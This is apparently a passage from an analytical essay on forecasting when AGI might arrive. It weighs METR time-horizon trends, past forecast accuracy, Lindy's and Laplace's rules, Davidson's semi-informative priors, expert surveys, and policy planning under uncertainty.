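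Extending the 2025 trend would have given a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the newer estimate uses new and harder tasks, but the extended trend was still much too low.

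A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach that horizon in about nine months, in the late summer of 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, people who plan for a long wait should revise their assumptions. The two trends reach that point only nine months apart, but they would reach a horizon of a hundred working years more than three years apart.

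Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated when a new method, reasoning models, arrived in 2024. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller for work that is harder to check than mathematics and programming. A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Mowshowitz points out that this is clear only if the graph includes models the company had not released. Outsiders who rely on public data could miss such an acceleration for months.

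The horizon is also hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those figures are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. METR has few tasks long enough to make the strongest models fail, so one or two results can change the estimate a lot.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's time-horizon measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or competing systems, and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. METR itself listed these differences from real work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.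 Witkin goes too far, since the same models have improved greatly on other kinds of test, but he is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for three days.

A more damaging criticism would be that performance on real work is growing more slowly than performance on the benchmark. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, so their horizon on real work was probably about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. If that ratio stayed the same, real work would be about eleven months behind the benchmark, and every forecast would be that much later. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, at least for tasks on which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He has only about four months of data on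 that, from June to October, which is too little to establish a trend.

### How recent forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

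His forecasts were more bullish than most, and several were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people considered extreme at the time, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

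Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small gain, although it can take as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. In both cases he gave the latest trend too little weight.

This is the most direct evidence we have on whether trends in AI are informative, and it counts clearly against the second ending of step 5. Over these 18 months, people who took the measurements seriously usually did better than people who discounted them. But this was a short period in which progress sped up, so cautious forecasters all did badly, whereas they would have done well in a slowdown. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on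 employment or the size of the economy.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes less than two years later. Todd had given such an event a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. AI had been getting better at hard questions with known answers but had almost no record of new insights to extrapolate from, and he had expected a larger gap between the two abilities.

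## Putting a probability on a discovery nobody can describe

Forecasters who have no trend to extend can still use how long people have already waited for a discovery. Several simple rules do this without a description of the discovery, so they are a fair test of the first ending of step 5, that an unforeseeable discovery must be far off.

### The Lindy rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He assumed that he had arrived at a random point in its existence, which gave him a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half. The future is three times as long as the past at the start of the middle half, and a third as long at the end. Gott therefore gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

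The same reasoning gives a general rule. Something that has lasted *a* years will last more than *t* further years only if those *a* years are less than a fraction a/(a + t) of its whole life. If the present is equally likely to be any point in that life, the chance of this is the fraction itself:

P(more than t further years) = a/(a + t)

The rule is often named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to discuss how long shows would run.

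In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to the wait for the next big idea in AI. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years. It gives a 25 per cent chance within three years, because the chance of waiting longer than *t* falls to 75 per cent when *t* is a third of *a*. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives an even chance within sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He points out that many people who think language models will be enough expect AGI to take about the same three to five years.

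The rule also gives a 10 per cent chance that the next advance as large as the transformer is more than 81 years away, and it implies an infinite average wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses a different version, in which the average further wait is proportional to the time already passed. If that average is nine years after nine years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is (9/(9 + t))², which gives an even chance of an advance within 3.7 years. A forecast of "nine more years" therefore implies much longer waits if nine years is the median than if it is the average.

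The size of the missing idea matters even more. If the singularity needs an idea as new as Turing's universal machine of 1936, people have already waited 90 years for it, and the rule gives only a 25 per cent chance of finding it within the next 30. So the rule gives reason to expect a long wait mainly if the strong version of the claim is true, and that version has the least evidence behind it.

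### Old dogs and long lists

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's reasoning fails once you know a thing's age, because you should then use what you know about how long such things usually last. If you pick something at random without knowing its age, there is still an even chance that it is in the first half of its life.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs in 1999. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

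Caves still considers the rule the best available when nobody can identify a typical timescale. A missing AI method fits this case better than a dog does, because discoveries have no known lifespan. But people do know that researchers tend to find easy ideas first, which lengthens the wait, and that a growing number of researchers shortens it. Alexander thinks these effects usually cancel out, but that the next wait will be shorter than the rule implies because AI research is growing unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute. That is plausible, but he is adding his own judgement about AI to the rule, and a collapse in funding would make the wait longer instead.

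The rule also leaves out every earlier advance. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula that includes them. If there have been S advances in the T years since the first one, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). The result depends on which advances one chooses to count. If only the transformer counts, the formula is the same as the Lindy rule and gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance within three years. Adding deep learning raises this to 29 per cent. Adding the multilayer perceptron as well, an early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967, lowers it to 14 per cent.

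### Laplace's rule and the starting date

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is how often it has risen before. His method also works for something that has never happened. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more failures will follow *n* failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

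m/(n + m + 1).

The answer depends heavily on the date from which failures are counted. Most of the starting dates below come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report on AGI for Open Philanthropy.

| Start of the wait | Years without success by 2026 | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 50% |
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 26 | 27% |
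| 1956, the first AI conference | 70 | 12% |
| 1650, when philosophers tried to express reasoning in symbols | 376 | 3% |
| 5000 BC, because people have always tried to save themselves work | 7,025 | 0.1% |

Anyone can get a long wait by choosing an early date, or a short one by choosing 2017. The last row is the least reasonable, because it gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as 2026. Davidson suggests weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to 3 to 5 per cent.

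Laplace's rule also has a technical fault, which is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 67 per cent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 per cent. They disagree because assuming that all values of *p* are equally likely means something different for a year than for a decade. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50 per cent. The formula becomes T/(T + t), where T is the time already passed without an earthquake and t is the period being forecast. This is the Lindy rule, so agreement between the two rules is not independent confirmation.

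Both rules also assume that success will come eventually. As *m* grows, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty, however long people have already failed. Zabell (1989) describes a similar result that the philosopher C. D. Broad found for balls drawn from an urn. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and the first 70 drawn are black, the chance that all of them are black is only 71/1,001, or about 7 per cent. Similarly, after 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives only a 7 per cent chance that the next 930 years will also pass without it. A person who suspects that AGI is impossible should not accept a rule that excludes that possibility from the start.

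### Davidson's priors

Davidson first applied Laplace's rule to AGI. At the end of 2020, 64 years after the field began, the rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He rejected this figure because the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project.

His solution was to choose a more realistic chance for the first year. If it is 1/N, then in the simplest version the chance of success within *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

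m/(N + n + m − 1).

In Laplace's rule, N is 2. Davidson's preferred value was 300, which gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 9 per cent if N is 100 and 1.5 per cent if N is 1,000.

He chose 300 by comparing AGI with several groups of past cases. He thought the most relevant group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, but allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and the chance that mathematicians prove a given notable conjecture, which is about one in 170 each year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

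Counting calendar years ignores how much effort goes into AI, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in all the research ever done on AI. Because AI research was growing faster than research in general, this raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8 per cent. Defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the computing power of the largest training run raised it to 15 per cent. He gave the three versions equal weight and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The combined estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 per cent) and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

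These figures give some support to the first ending of step 5. Someone who knew only how long people had been trying, and with what resources, could reasonably expect AGI to be a long way off. But little of this pessimism comes from the failures themselves. With N at 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone using this model could put the chance by 2036 well below 5 per cent only if they had believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

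A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the framework, called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take, and that other methods with similar assumptions give similar results. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of N is still largely a matter of opinion.

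### What has happened since 2021

Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sarma and colleagues report that the largest runs already cost between $100 million and $1 billion in early 2026. In one of Davidson's central calculations, using his alternative assumption of $100 billion raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7 to 13 per cent, so the extra spending matters, but not enormously.

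Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures has fared worse. At one chance in 170 a year, about 0.3 of 100 open problems should be resolved in six months. In 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved. The two lists differ, and Davidson considered this his least informative comparison, but neither fact can explain such a large gap. The old rate was based on the work of human mathematicians, and it stopped applying when AI systems started working on the problems. A base rate for the discovery of new AI methods could fail in the same way.

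The calendar-year version of the model would now put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 2.6 per cent, with the chance for each year slightly lower than before. Between 2020 and 2026, AI progressed from GPT-3 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, yet the model counts those years only as six more failures to reach AGI. Davidson warned that the model leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and he meant its result as a starting point for people to revise. The result was a sensible starting point in 2020, but citing it unrevised in 2026 ignores most of what people have learned since.

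### Possibilities nobody has formulated

A forecaster can use a waiting-time rule to estimate the probability of the next advance without considering what it might be, but one who compares particular routes to AGI has to leave room for routes that nobody has thought of. In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this problem in science generally. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, requires a complete list of hypotheses, so scientists have to end the list with something like "none of the above", which Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis.

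Evidence can't properly test the hypothesis that the singularity requires a discovery nobody can describe. To update the probability of a hypothesis, you need to know how probable it makes the evidence. *Rule of succession* says the probability of the evidence is "indeterminate" until someone specifies what the "something else" is.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance that AGI would come from improved language models, 30 per cent that it would come from LeCun's world models and 30 per cent that it would come from something nobody had proposed. In 2026 a language model solves a famous mathematical problem. She thinks this had a 50 per cent chance of happening if the first hypothesis is true and a 20 per cent chance if the second is. If she puts the chance under the third hypothesis at 5 per cent, her confidence in that hypothesis should fall to about 5 per cent. If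 she puts it at 50 per cent, her confidence should rise to 37 per cent. She has no good way to choose between these two estimates of the chance under the third hypothesis.

She can still compare the first two hypotheses, because the odds between language models and world models change from 4:3 to 10:3 whatever she decides about the catch-all. Shimony doubted that a catch-all should have a definite probability, and some later philosophers recommend leaving it unspecified and stating the other probabilities on the assumption that one of the known hypotheses is right. This is honest, but it doesn't settle the dispute over step 5, which is largely about how likely that assumption is to be true.

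Recent work on "growing awareness" studies how people should revise their probabilities when somebody thinks of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people should keep the ratios between their old probabilities. If the forecaster hears of a new method and gives it 10 of the catch-all's 30 per cent, the ratio of language models to world models should stay at 4 to 3. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility may be more relevant to one old hypothesis than to another. For example, if the new method added to language models, hearing of it could be a good reason to favour them.

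Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next thing they observe will be of a kind they haven't seen before. In 1953 Good, who later proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, published a method for this that he credited to Turing. If a biologist has caught 200 butterflies, and 14 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 14/200, or 7 per cent. The method works well for large samples of similar things. Alexander's list of AI landmarks has only six entries, all of different kinds, so the method would give a 100 per cent chance that the next one will be of a new kind too. That may well be true, but the method doesn't estimate when the next one will come.

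### Uncertainty without probabilities

Perhaps nobody should put a probability on a discovery that nobody can describe. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year, but a business owner judging a completely new product has no comparable figure. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the obsolescence of a new invention, for which he thought nobody could calculate a probability.

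The usual reply, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that people's decisions imply probabilities whether or not they state them. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2036. On average, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is more than 5 per cent. A minister who refuses to spend the money because nobody can know the chance is acting as if it were below 5 per cent.

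Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this reply is too simple. In one of his examples, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability explains both preferences, because red and black in the second urn can't both be less likely than 50 per cent. Some people keep these preferences even after someone explains the inconsistency to them.

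A range of probabilities fits such preferences better and is often enough for a decision. Davidson's range for AGI by 2036 was 1 to 18 per cent. If the preparations would prevent $200 billion of damage, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5 per cent, so the minister could approve them without choosing a figure within the range. If they would prevent only $20 billion, the threshold would be 5 per cent, which lies inside the range, and she would need to consider the probability more closely.

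Knight's distinction is therefore a good reason to distrust exact figures, but not to assume that AGI is far off. In another Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the belief that because no forecast is certain, there is nothing to worry about.

### What experts say when asked

Another way to get a probability is to ask experts. In the largest recent survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median answer was a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

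The researchers also said when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. This gap makes little sense, since an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. These questions asked for dates, unlike the AAAI survey, but an answer that moves by decades when the wording changes is probably not a settled belief.

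The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

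The 2050 date is easy to misread because it excludes the 20 per cent chance that the panel would not agree before 2100. Including that chance puts the probability at roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and at 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The wording is also a problem, because a footnote describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a much higher standard. Panellists also had to predict what other panellists would believe, which isn't quite the same as predicting AI. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving this kind of question.

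Experts have no track record on AGI itself, but some of their other forecasts can be checked. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent. AI solved one in 2026. The median expert on the spring 2026 panel predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey had closed.

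These results suggest that the panel's dates for AGI may also be too late, particularly since its members answered before most of the year's mathematical results. But the panel could still be right that the last parts of AGI will take decades, even if it was too cautious about measurable skills. The median expert thought AGI more likely to come after 2050 than before, which gives some support to people who expect a long wait. But the median expert also saw about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, so the survey doesn't support being confident that the wait will be long.

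### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to worry less about the exact date and to prepare for several plausible futures. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Genewein and colleagues also doubt the usefulness of single dates, because when growth is exponential, small uncertainties about its rate soon compound, and a median forecast may then be of little use for decisions.

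In practice, this means starting with policies that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely new method. The RAND report's examples include hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, tracking what those systems can do, and setting up ways for countries to coordinate. None of these requires knowing what the missing method is. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict safety rules in the near future are based on the assumption that AGI may come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is based on the assumption that there will be time to react. The report recommends stating these assumptions about timing openly and deciding in advance what evidence would change them. For example, if AI systems were doing more than half of AI research, planners who expected a long wait should reconsider.

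Governments can also tie different policies to different signs. Security measures should take effect as soon as a dangerous ability exists in a laboratory, even if no product uses it yet. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but the laws and programmes that provide it take years to set up, so governments need to prepare them earlier. According to the report, many of these preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within the next few years.

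Planning of this kind reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it. One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the worst possible regret. A government would regret $1 billion if it spent that much on preparations it didn't need, and $19 billion if it failed to prepare and lost $20 billion. Under this rule it should prepare, but it should also prepare for an alien invasion with the same costs. Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to possible catastrophes can justify almost any amount of spending. They propose planning for futures that are plausible as well as serious, but deciding which futures are plausible takes at least a rough idea of their probability.
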